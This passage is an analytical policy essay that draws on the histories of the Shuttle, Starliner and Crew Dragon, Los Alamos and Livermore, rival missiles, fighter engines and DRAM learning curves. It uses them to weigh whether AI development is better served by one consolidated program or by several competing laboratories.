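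The pressure also affected missions that had not yet flown. Two probes, Galileo and Ulysses, had to launch in May or early June 1986 or wait a year for the planets to line up again. Each needed a Centaur, a booster full of liquid hydrogen and oxygen that would ride in the Shuttle's cargo bay behind the astronauts. About three months before launch, NASA had granted several safety waivers and was considering more. After the accident, it found more than $75 million for improvements, including safety features it had left off these two boosters in the rush. It later decided not to fly Centaur on the Shuttle.

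Most of the pressure on the Shuttle program came from NASA's own promises and from the number of payloads with no other way into space. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellite customers, whom NASA wanted to keep, but no rival was about to overtake the Shuttle. When every payload shares one vehicle, a delay to one mission pushes back those behind it. After NASA cancelled a 1985 flight because of a faulty satellite, it had to rearrange several others.

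The Rogers Commission questioned everyone who had a key role in the decision to launch Challenger and found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed them to go ahead. But it concluded that reliance on the Shuttle had created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate", and recommended that the country avoid depending on a single launch system again. The Shuttle program hurried even though it had no domestic competitor, which is evidence against the view that a merged AI program would be more patient than competing laboratories. However, a single program that had promised less might have hurried less.

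### What stopped in 1986 and in 2003

The Shuttle did not fly again until 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident. Galileo left more than three years late, in October 1989. The Hubble Space Telescope and Ulysses, also due to fly in 1986, did not launch until 1990, and military satellites were delayed too.

The older rockets helped little. The government had been running down its supply, and some of the remaining rockets proved unreliable. Titan rockets failed in August 1985 and April 1986, the second time just above the launch pad, and a Delta failed in May. For several months the country had almost no way to launch a large satellite. Aldridge's complementary rocket, the Titan IV, first flew in June 1989, more than four years after he won permission to buy it and nine months after the Shuttle resumed flying.

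The government then reversed its policy of relying on the Shuttle, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. The Pentagon raised its planned purchase of Titan IVs from 10 to 23, which was easier because it had already ordered the first ones. It moved some 20 navigation satellites to a new medium-sized rocket, and more than 20 communications satellites went to commercial launchers. NASA estimated that the Shuttle could fly at most 14 times a year, and it never again flew more than eight times in a year.

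This change limited the damage when NASA lost a second orbiter. Columbia broke up during reentry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Shuttle was grounded for almost 30 months, nearly as long as after Challenger, but this time military and commercial satellites kept launching on other rockets. The most serious interruption was to the International Space Station, because its remaining large sections could travel only on the Shuttle.

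Three people were living on the station when Columbia was lost. They came home in May 2003 in a Soyuz, a Russian capsule already docked there as a lifeboat. For the next three years, Russian spacecraft carried the station's crews and supplies. These flights kept the station running but could not expand it, and the partners cut the permanent crew from three to two to save water and food.

The Soyuz was available as a backup because another country had kept a separate program going for decades and had become a partner, not because NASA had commissioned it. The Navy's work on thermal diffusion had similarly rescued the Manhattan Project. But a foreign program is an uncertain backup, because its government decides whether to help and how much to charge. After retiring the Shuttle in 2011, NASA depended entirely on the Soyuz to send astronauts to the station and paid as much as $90 million a seat,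 according to NASA's Office of Inspector General. In October 2018, a Soyuz rocket failed two minutes after launch. Both crew members survived, but nobody could send people to the station until Russia resumed flights almost eight weeks later.

### Two spacecraft for astronauts

NASA began its Commercial Crew Program in 2010 to prevent another gap in the country's ability to launch people. Companies would own the spacecraft and sell rides to NASA. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing for the Starliner capsule and $2.6 billion with SpaceX for Crew Dragon. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any cost overruns. The two capsules have different designs and launch on different rockets, the Atlas V and the Falcon 9, so one flaw should not ground both.

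Boeing was the favourite because NASA's evaluators had rated its proposal above SpaceX's and it had worked on human spaceflight for decades. One of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsules exploded during a ground test in April 2019. But Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in May 2020, received NASA certification that year and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The auditors concluded that Boeing's experience had made NASA overconfident, which led it to accept unrealistic schedules.

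NASA head Jared Isaacman reviewed Starliner's history in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026). On its first test flight, an uncrewed one in December 2019, a wrongly set clock made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much and miss its planned orbit. Before the second attempt, in August 2021, 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system would not open. The capsule reached the space station in May 2022, but three thrusters failed on the way. Investigators often fixed the immediate cause and looked no further, or accepted the problem as unexplained.

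On 5 June 2024 Starliner launched with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a flight of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters shut down and it could no longer move forward. The astronauts and controllers got four of them working again and docked. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, attributes the problem to overheating, which partly vaporised some of the propellant before it reached the thrusters and made badly secured valve seals swell and restrict the flow.

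NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether Starliner could safely bring the two astronauts back. NASA sent the capsule home without a crew in September, then launched the next Crew Dragon with two people instead of four. Wilmore and Williams came home in the spare seats in March 2025. Starliner lost another thruster on the way down but landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. One more failure on the same axis would have killed anyone on board, according to the investigators' report, which The Space Review's *We failed them* describes.

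### The wish for two providers

In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The investigators identified three organisational root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and didn't know the spacecraft well enough to certify it. Boeing's engineering had allowed thrusters to operate outside the conditions they were qualified for. NASA's desire to keep two different crew spacecraft had also influenced its judgements about risk.

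The last finding matters most for the choice between one program and several. Many people in the Commercial Crew Program believed that its managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. Some participants in the debates felt that NASA's engineers had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The investigators concluded that the program's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor", according to the space news site SpaceQ.

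NASA's schedule for the crewed flight made this worse. The agency set more than 30 launch dates, and in the five years before the flight, the team spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. NASA could have waited, because it already had a working spacecraft in Crew Dragon during four of those years. NASA's managers hurried partly because they wanted to save the second system. A government that values having two AI laboratories might likewise overlook failed safety tests at the weaker one to keep it in business.

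The policy of having two providers, which had encouraged the risky launch, also made a safer return possible. If Starliner had been the only American capsule, officials would have had to choose between using a spacecraft they did not trust and asking Russia for help. Because Crew Dragon was available, they could wait, run tests and eventually decide not to bring the crew home on Starliner.

### What the second contract bought

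If NASA had signed only one contract in 2014, Boeing would probably have won it. The agency would have had no American crew spacecraft from 2020 to the present and would have kept depending on Russia throughout the war in Ukraine. Flying twelve crews of four on Soyuz at $90 million a seat would have cost about $4.3 billion, compared with a little over $8 billion for the two commercial contracts as they stood in 2026. But Russia might not have been able to build enough capsules, since each one holds only three people.

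SpaceX's contract therefore gave NASA the reliable access to the station it wanted, which nobody could be sure of in 2014. Boeing's contract has so far produced two test flights without a crew and one crewed flight that went badly wrong. Because the price was fixed, Boeing bore much of the loss and has written off more than $2 billion on Starliner. But NASA also paid SpaceX $17 million to bring forward flights that Starliner should have made, and the auditors questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing for missions that may never fly.

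The low-cost backup arrangement also had a drawback. Because NASA was buying a service, it left much of the engineering to the companies and had only limited rights to see their data. The auditors found that NASA did not use even those rights to examine failures in Boeing's flight simulator. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, notes that SpaceX also had technical problems in Dragon's early years. A hands-off contract did less harm in SpaceX's case, but this approach made it harder for NASA to tell a good supplier from a bad one.

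| System | Time out of service | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, after Challenger | 32 months, 1986–1988 | US astronaut flights and most large government payloads | A few launches on older rockets |
| Shuttle, after Columbia | Almost 30 months, 2003–2005 | US astronaut flights and construction of the station | Satellite launches, and station crews on Soyuz |
| Soyuz, after a failed launch | Almost 8 weeks, 2018 | All crew launches to the station | Work by the crew already on board |
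| Starliner, after its crewed test | At least 27 months, from September 2024 | Starliner flights | Crew launches on Dragon and Soyuz |

Starliner has been out of service almost as long as the Shuttle was after either accident, yet its absence has interrupted very little. Having a second system did not protect NASA completely, though. For about two weeks in July 2024, NASA had no American spacecraft that it could launch with a crew, because two unrelated failures overlapped. Starliner was docked with faulty thrusters, and SpaceX could not fly the Falcon 9 because one had failed on a satellite launch.

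As of December 2026, NASA still has no working American backup for Crew Dragon. It plans to fly Starliner uncrewed no later than January 2027 and with a crew in 2028, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Boeing has added heat protection and is redesigning the valves. Until Starliner carries people safely, a long grounding of the Falcon 9 would leave NASA with only the Soyuz, on which American astronauts still fly in exchange for cosmonauts' seats on Dragon.

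SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon within a few years, Lapointe (2026) reported in *SpaceX Is Retiring Crew Dragon, Forcing NASA to Bet Big*, and NASA expected to pay part of the cost of repairing Starliner's thrusters so that it can take over. Emily B puts Dragon's retirement no later than 2030, about when the station is due to close, and expects only three handovers between the two capsules before then. The program's founders had imagined dozens. Starliner may therefore not be ready as a backup until Crew Dragon is about to retire. When private companies own the systems, either company can withdraw for its own reasons, and NASA can keep two systems only by continuing to pay for both.

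### The lunar landers

NASA again wanted two suppliers for the landers in Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon, but Congress gave it about a quarter of the money it had requested for them that year. In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone, for $2.9 billion. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, protested and then sued, and lost both times. Two years later, with more support from Congress, NASA awarded Blue Origin a $3.4 billion contract for a second lander, which it planned to use on a later mission.

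By October 2025 SpaceX was behind schedule and had not shown that it could refuel its lander in orbit, which the plan required. NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, said he would open the first landing to competitors, and both SpaceX and Blue Origin offered faster plans. With only one contractor, he would have had nobody ready to take over. The second award, made two years earlier, gave NASA some bargaining power before Blue Origin had landed anything on the Moon.

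In 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from the first landing to a test in Earth orbit. The test will take place in 2027, but Wall reported in October, in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026), that NASA had set no firm launch date. According to *NASA's Human Landing System*, a presentation by Creech, the manager of the lander program, the crew's Orion capsule will dock first with Blue Origin's test lander and then with SpaceX's. CBS News reported in *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) that NASA hopes to land astronauts in 2028 and won't choose between the landers until tests make the choice obvious. Testing both landers before choosing is close to the down-selection that Nelson recommended to the Air Force.

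The two landers have very different designs and launch on different rockets. SpaceX's is 52 metres tall, burns methane in six engines and lowers its crew in an elevator. Blue Origin's is 16 metres tall, burns hydrogen in three engines and has a ladder. But they do not yet provide two independent ways of reaching the Moon. The crew reaches either lander in the same Orion capsule on the same NASA rocket, for which there is no second supplier, and all three launches of the 2027 test are to leave from Cape Canaveral. A fault in Orion or a hurricane in Florida could stop both. Creech also lists returning Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket to flight and rebuilding a launch pad among the work still to finish.

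### How far the comparison with AI reaches

A country with one AI program could lose access to AI much as the United States lost access to space in 1986. If it found a dangerous flaw in the only model that its hospitals, power companies and armed forces used, it would have to keep running the model or switch it off without a replacement. The loss would be smaller if the flaw lay only in a new model, because older ones could keep working while engineers investigated, a fallback that the grounded Shuttle fleet did not offer.

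The history of launch also suggests that a government has to build a backup long before it needs one. Titan IV took more than four years from approval to first flight, and Starliner is still not certified 12 years after the contract. A government that merged its AI laboratories and later regretted it might have to wait years for a second team to catch up, and frontier models improve so fast that the team might never catch up.

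The good record of backups in spaceflight can't settle how many advanced AI programs there should be, because an extra AI program can endanger everyone. An extra launch system costs money and occasionally risks a crew, but it makes losing access to space less likely. The two Shuttle accidents killed 14 people, all of them on board, and another spacecraft would not have made life much more dangerous for anyone on the ground.

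NASA could also see its failures and stop launches. Controllers watched Starliner's thrusters shut down, and nobody could launch another capsule without the agency's consent. A flaw in an AI model may go unnoticed until thousands of companies use the model, and the developer can't shut down copies that other people have made.

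## Defence: governments that run rivals inside one program

A government can create competition itself by paying two organisations to work on the same problem and deciding how much business each one gets. American defence officials have done this since the 1950s with nuclear warheads, missiles and jet engines. This sometimes produced better weapons for less money, but in other cases the government paid twice for much the same thing.

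### A second weapons laboratory

Until 1952, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the wartime atomic bombs, designed all of America's nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer objected. He had left Los Alamos and was now advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The Commission gave in after pressure from the Defense and State Departments. Popular histories credit a briefing that Teller gave the Secretary of Defense in March 1952, but *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) points out that Teller, a physicist from Chicago, could not have arranged one on his own.

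The new laboratory opened that September on a former naval air base at Livermore, California, to work on designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), one purpose was to reduce the risk that the country's only weapon designers would all have the same blind spots.

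Livermore began badly. Its first test device, in March 1953, exploded so weakly that part of the tower holding it stayed upright. The second also fizzled, and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, asked, "Where are the new ideas?" Livermore's next disappointment was a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in April 1954, which released about a tenth of the energy the bomb's designers had predicted. *Koon* (2020), a history blog post named after that test, tells this story.

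Livermore's designs started to work in 1955. The government could wait because Los Alamos was supplying the weapons the armed forces needed. A sole laboratory that failed three times in a row would probably have had to switch to safer designs.

### The Polaris warhead

At a naval conference in 1956, Teller announced that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead for a submarine-launched missile. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any such weapon then in existence (Bartman 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). Los Alamos took only a token part in the study that followed, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, and Livermore won the work in August 1957. Two months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Navy had planned to have its first missiles ready in 1963 but sent them to sea in 1960, carrying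 Livermore's W47 warhead.

Many of those warheads would not have worked. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) explains that a warhead must not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its conventional explosive at a single point. Livermore had not met this requirement for the W47 when the United States suspended nuclear tests in 1958, so its designers added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way as the weapon armed itself. Corrosion later stopped the device from moving fully. Inspectors found the fault in so many sampled warheads that they expected "a large fraction" to be duds, with more failing each year. After tests resumed, Livermore replaced the primary, the small fission bomb that sets off the main explosion, and tested the new one.

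Competition with Los Alamos probably did little to cause this. Los Alamos was hardly trying to win the contract, and the hurry came from Sputnik and the test moratorium. But Livermore was a young laboratory with a string of failures, so it had good reason to promise what its older rival would not. A government that awards warhead or AI work based on promises should expect the laboratory that most needs the work to make the bolder ones.

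### How the laboratories checked each other

Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work less often than they do now, because a test in the Nevada desert would show whether a design worked. In one famous case, Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos scientists showed that it was not feasible. Livermore's own staff would have found that conclusion harder to reach, because their colleagues' jobs depended on the project.

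Rivals can also raise false alarms. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, judged it unsafe and advised against building it. They were wrong, according to Washington Monthly, and Los Alamos took the verdict as an insult. Even so, a mistaken objection usually wastes only time and some goodwill, and an unnoticed dangerous flaw can do far more harm than that.

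Having two laboratories did not protect the country from gaps in knowledge that both shared. Radioactive material inside a warhead decays, and designers at both had underestimated how much this would weaken the explosion. When Livermore tested an aged W45 warhead and Los Alamos an aged B43 bomb, each gave only half its expected yield. The problem affected six Los Alamos designs and one of Livermore's. Miller and colleagues calculated that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to deal with problems, and that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. They were Livermore managers arguing against a test ban, so they had reason to stress the value of tests, but they also described embarrassing faults in their own laboratory's weapons.

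The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the laboratories now depend much more on each other's judgement. Every year, a team from each laboratory examines problems the other is working on. They share a supercomputer but write their simulation programs separately so that they can compare the results. This is a useful model for AI because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system would turn against its makers. Much would therefore depend on a second group with the same skills and access to the same secrets, but different methods.

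Such reviewers may go easy on each other. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation that opposes nuclear weapons, argued in 1996 that peer review did more to protect both laboratories' programs and funding than to expose their mistakes. The quarrels over the X-ray laser and the W88 are evidence against this, but both took place before the test ban. Since then the two laboratories have shared an interest in persuading Congress that they can maintain the weapons without testing them.

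How officials run a contest also affects how much the rivals learn from each other. In the 2000s the laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be easier to make and maintain. Both produced inventive designs, but the contest left deep resentment. The National Academies blamed the procedure, which kept each side's experts from questioning the other's ideas before officials saw the finished designs. The Academies recommended that officials put the requirements and selection criteria in writing beforehand and give competitors time to answer criticism.

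### Safer weapons or more weapons

Supporters of the two-laboratory system say it made nuclear weapons safer. The National Academies credit it with helping to develop insensitive high explosives, which are very hard to set off by accident. Rezendes (1992) told Congress in *Nuclear Weapons Complex* that Los Alamos tried to reduce the risk of scattering plutonium in an accident by using uranium instead, while Livermore kept the plutonium apart from the explosive. The laboratories also borrowed from each other. Livermore's warhead for the Peacekeeper missile contained a major component from a Los Alamos design.

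Critics say the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore created demand for weapons nobody had asked for. The historian Sybil Francis thinks it drove the arms race as much as the contest with the Soviet Union did, according to the New York Times article *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011). In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked that "the Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy". Francis's doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, describes an informal rule against the laboratories duplicating each other's work. Livermore had to offer something different from Los Alamos, which often meant a new kind of warhead. Rezendes, of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, confirmed that ideas for new or improved weapons generally came from the laboratories and not from the armed forces.

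It is hard to say how many weapons the rivalry added, because the Soviet Union, which might have served as a comparison, also founded a second weapons laboratory in 1955. But the critics' account of the incentives is convincing, and it also explains the gains in safety. Each laboratory competed on whatever won contracts. For most of the Cold War the armed forces wanted warheads that were small, light and powerful, and the laboratories supplied them. Safety and security features improved most in the later years, when officials were asking for them. A government that ran two AI laboratories would have to pay for safety to make them compete on it, because rewarding the more capable model would produce a race for capability at public expense.

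In 1991 the two laboratories themselves estimated that combining some of their work on plutonium, tritium, explosives and testing would save $50 million to $100 million a year, less than one percent of the $12 billion annual budget for nuclear defence. The estimate did not cover a full merger. *Recommendations for the Nuclear Weapons Complex of the Future* (2005), by a task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, said that the laboratories "aggressively seek independence", which led to duplicate facilities and higher costs.

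Nobody managed to close either Los Alamos or Livermore. In 1995 a panel appointed by the Secretary of Energy proposed moving Livermore's weapons design to Los Alamos, the Los Angeles Times reported in *It’s Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists*. Ten years later the Advisory Board's task force suggested that the country might need only one of the two laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* noted that any closure might meet "fatal political opposition". When the Department of Energy chose between two designs, it often considered which laboratory needed the work to keep its skills. This kept a second laboratory as insurance, but it also meant that neither had to fear permanently losing the competition.

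### Planned and unplanned duplication in missiles

The Air Force's first intercontinental missile, Atlas, had a risky design. To save weight, its builders gave it steel walls so thin that it would collapse without pressure inside. All its engines started on the ground because engineers were not sure they could start one at high altitude. In 1955 General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, hired another company to build a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Titan had a rigid body and a separate second stage with an engine that started in flight. Schriever's office also chose different suppliers for the main components, so that trouble at one factory would be less likely to stop both projects.

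Atlas worked and entered service in 1959, about two and a half years before Titan, so the country had not needed the backup it paid for. Titan still brought some benefit, because one office managed both missiles and could move parts between them. A later version of Atlas flew with a guidance system first intended for Titan. The Air Force retired both original missiles by 1965, when it had a cheaper one that it could launch faster. A larger successor, Titan II, stayed in service until 1987, and its descendants launched satellites for even longer.

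In the mid-1950s the Air Force and the Army both wanted a missile with a range of about 2,400 kilometres, and the Pentagon let each develop its own, Thor for the Air Force and Jupiter for the Army. In 1956 the Secretary of Defense ruled that the Air Force would operate all missiles of that range, but the Army kept developing Jupiter. Officials planned to choose one after tests, but they ordered both after Sputnik was launched. The Air Force put Thors in Britain and helped Italy and Turkey field Jupiters. All of them were out of service by the end of 1963.

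This duplication gave little protection against failure because the two missiles shared their riskiest parts. They used nearly the same rocket engine, and failures of its fuel pump destroyed missiles of both types during tests. They also carried the same warhead, the W49, which Atlas used too. The W49 was one of the Los Alamos designs that aged in unexpected ways, so a serious fault in it could have disabled all three types of missile at once.

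The Air Force paid for Titan to differ from Atlas where Atlas was most likely to fail. Thor and Jupiter differed mainly in which service had ordered them. The AI companies, with their separate owners but similar methods, look more like Thor and Jupiter. A government that wanted a rival as different as Titan would have to ask for it, for instance by requiring a second laboratory to use a different method of keeping its models under control.

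### The F100 and the F110

In the 1970s one company, Pratt & Whitney, supplied the F100 engine for both of the Air Force's new fighters, the twin-engined F-15 and the single-engined F-16. When the Navy dropped its plan to buy a related engine, the Air Force had to renegotiate its contract with a company that no longer had any competition. The price rose by $522 million, according to Rodriguez in *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*. Once in service, the engine sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in the air. It also wore out quickly, and the Air Force complained that the company was slow to respond.

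The Air Force first paid General Electric to adapt an engine it had already developed into an alternative, the F110. Congress provided $82.5 million for this, and $33 million came from existing funds. In 1983 the Air Force asked General Electric and Pratt & Whitney for bids and warned that it might divide the order. The next year it did, giving General Electric the F-16's engines and Pratt & Whitney the F-15's. From then on, it held a contest every year to decide each company's share.

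GAO found in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) that dividing the order cost more at first than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force accepted the extra cost because it expected lower prices in later contests, more attentive suppliers and protection if one factory stopped. It seems to have been right. According to Sullivan's later GAO testimony, *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010), over the first four years the Air Force spent nearly 30 percent less on buying engines and about 16 percent less on running them than it had forecast, a saving of about 21 percent over the engines' whole lives. The new engines were also twice as reliable and easy to maintain as the old F100, by the measures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chart Page*.

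The savings are partly guesswork, since nobody knows what a single supplier would have charged. But engine prices, which had been rising, stopped rising after General Electric arrived. Conditions were also unusually good, because both companies were making small changes to existing engines. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists this low technical risk among the reasons for success. Building a frontier AI model by an untried method would carry more technical risk.

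The contest changed how Pratt & Whitney behaved. Its original F100 was technically ambitious and caused years of trouble. When the Air Force held an engine competition for its next fighter, the company offered a more conservative design and beat General Electric's more ambitious one. Pratt & Whitney thus became the only engine supplier for the F-22, and it soon had an even larger fighter program to itself.

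### The F-35's second engine

The United States planned to buy 2,443 production F-35s, a single-engined fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marines. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2010) records that in 1996 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's F135 engine. General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed the F136, which would fit the aircraft without any changes. From its 2007 budget onwards, the Pentagon tried to drop the F136, but Congress kept paying for it. The Pentagon thought the savings would not cover the cost, and that the risk of one engine fault grounding every F-35 was very low.

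In 2010 Sullivan compared relying on the F135 engine alone with keeping two suppliers. Finishing, buying and maintaining the F135 alone would cost $62.5 billion in 2002 dollars. Sullivan also estimated the additional cost of keeping two suppliers, and how much competition would have to save to cover it.

| | Orders split 50/50 | Orders split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra development ($ billion) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
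| Extra cost of producing the engines ($ billion) | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Extra production support ($ billion) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total extra cost ($ billion) | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Savings needed if competition began in 2015 (%) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Savings needed if competition began in 2017 (%) | 14.1 | 11.3 |

Most of the extra cost comes from production. When two companies share the orders, each builds fewer engines and has less chance to learn to build them cheaply. The extra cost is 7 to 9 percent of $62.5 billion, but the savings must be larger than that to break even because the government pays for the second engine early and recovers the money over decades. The Air Force's fighter engine contest had saved 21 percent, so savings of 10 to 14 percent were plausible but not guaranteed. The estimate of the extra cost had also grown by more than a billion dollars in two years.

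The F136 had not put much pressure on its rival, the F135, by then. The F135's development had cost about 50% more than the original contract, and the price of its basic version had risen from a planned $12.5 million to $17.7 million. The F136 was about three years behind and had never flown, so Pratt & Whitney did not yet risk losing any orders to it.

Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, said officials had been unable to confirm the hoped-for savings. Congressman Jim Marshall pointed out that the Pentagon's own analyses had put the second engine, the F136, between break-even and profitable, and he called the decision "a pretty close call", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Pentagon said it would need another $2.9 billion to make the F136 competitive, although GAO found that the estimate was not detailed. The government had already spent about the same amount on the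 engine. In 2011 Congress stopped funding the engine and the Pentagon cancelled it.

The remaining engine, the F135, has had a mixed record. In June 2014 one caught fire as an F-35 was about to take off in Florida, and the armed forces grounded the whole fleet for almost two weeks. By 2022 a shortage of working engines was keeping dozens of aircraft on the ground. The next year GAO reported that the F-35's electronics needed much more cooling than the F135's designers had allowed for. The extra heat wears the engine out early and will add an estimated $38 billion to maintenance costs. By then General Electric had developed a new engine with government money, but the Pentagon chose to pay Pratt & Whitney to upgrade the old one.

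It would be unfair to compare that $38 billion with the roughly $5 billion that the second engine would have cost. The F136 had to fit the same aircraft and meet the same requirements, so the extra demand for cooling might have worn it out too. A second engine would have been more useful against a shortage, or a fire caused by a fault in one company's design. It would also have given officials another supplier to turn to while they argued over who should pay for repairs.

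### The Soviet race to the Moon

The Soviet Union owned every organisation in its space program, yet its Moon effort was less unified than NASA's. Engineers worked in design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer who sought support from ministers, generals and Communist Party leaders. Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched Sputnik, wanted to land cosmonauts with a giant rocket, the N1. Vladimir Chelomei, who employed the son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a different rocket and spacecraft. In August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy set Apollo's goal, the leadership told Korolev to land a cosmonaut and Chelomei to fly one around the Moon.

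Khrushchev fell from power two months later, and Chelomei lost his protector. In 1965 the leadership rearranged the flight around the Moon so that a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau would ride on Chelomei's rocket. Korolev had also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, over which fuel the N1 should burn. Glushko would not build the engines Korolev wanted, so Korolev turned to a designer of aircraft engines who had little experience with rockets. The N1's first stage needed 30 of his engines. To save time and money, the program never fired the complete stage on the ground before launching it.

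All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and one explosion wrecked the launch pad. In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau and stopped the project. Rivalry contributed to the defeat by dividing scarce money and talent, and a personal dispute kept the best engine builder away from the most important rocket. The Soviet Union had also started late and spent much less than the United States, and Korolev died in 1966. Chelomei's rocket, however, launched Soviet space stations and satellites for decades under the name Proton.

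The Soviet government had several programs and the authority to close any of them, but it had no equivalent of the office Schriever ran for Atlas and Titan. No technical body independent of the chief designers could compare their plans and make a choice last, so a chief designer's chances depended heavily on his friends in the leadership. Nationalising the American AI companies and keeping them as competing laboratories could produce a similar struggle, with directors lobbying the White House for chips and electricity.

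### What the buyer needs

Managed rivalry works only if the buyer can judge the results. The Air Force's engineers could measure an engine's thrust, count its breakdowns and compare repair bills. Officials have no comparably reliable test for AI safety methods, so they would need their own experts with full access to both AI laboratories. They might do best to copy the yearly reviews between Los Alamos and Livermore.

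The engine programs also support Nelson's advice to compare designs while development is still cheap. General Electric's fighter engine was ready to compete after about $115 million of public money, partly because it drew on earlier work. The F-35's second engine was still years from competing after $2.9 billion, and by then each further year of delay raised the savings it would have to produce.

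The rivals must also be independent of each other in the ways that matter. Officials can check this by listing what the programs share, such as suppliers, training data, safety tests and assumptions.

Finally, the buyer must be able to penalize the supplier that does worse. This is difficult because a buyer who wants to keep two suppliers cannot easily close one. NASA's managers faced this problem with Starliner, and the Department of Energy never solved it with its laboratories. The fighter engine contest offers a compromise, in which a company that did poorly one year lost orders but stayed in business and could win them back. A government could similarly divide computing power between two AI laboratories and give more to the one with the better safety record. It would also need the power to halt either laboratory immediately because, unlike a fighter engine that loses a contest, an unsafe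 AI model can do damage long before the next year's results come in.

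## How a long-lived program learns: the semiconductor record

If two factories had split the F-35's engine orders, each would have learned more slowly, and the same reasoning supports a consolidated AI program. Experience would build up in one place, teams could stay together for years, and funding might outlast setbacks that would ruin a company. Nobody would repeat work another laboratory had done. Chipmaking is a good test of these claims because economists have measured how fast its companies learn, and governments have tried several combinations of shared and competing research.

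### What two producers lose by splitting the work

A learning curve is the regular fall in cost or error as an organisation accumulates experience. The usual formula is C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b), where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* measures how fast the producer learns. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if costs fall 20 percent with each doubling, *b* is about 0.32. At that rate, if two producers split the same total output equally, each has unit costs 25 percent higher (1/0.8 = 1.25) than a single producer that made all of it, because each is one doubling behind.

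That figure assumes that companies learn nothing from each other. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested the assumption on DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90 percent of its output may be faulty, but with practice the share can fall below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly sales figures for 32 companies and seven generations of chip, from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares with a standard model of competition.

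Chip production costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. A company learned over three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country. If a company's experience is modeled as its own past output plus a fraction of everyone else's, the estimated fraction is roughly 0.3. Two equal producers splitting the output of a single producer would then each have 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 of its experience. Their costs would be about 15 percent higher than the single producer's, compared with 25 percent higher if neither learned from the other.

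| Equal producers | Extra unit cost if they learn nothing from rivals (%) | Extra unit cost if rivals' output counts for 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 42 | 22 |
| 5 | 68 | 30 |

Splitting the work among rivals therefore has a disadvantage, but with five producers, learning from rivals removes more than half of it. The typical DRAM maker gained more experience from its competitors than from its own factories, because their combined output was more than three times its own. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread between companies. Engineers may have changed jobs, companies may have traded information, or joint-venture partners may have shared it.

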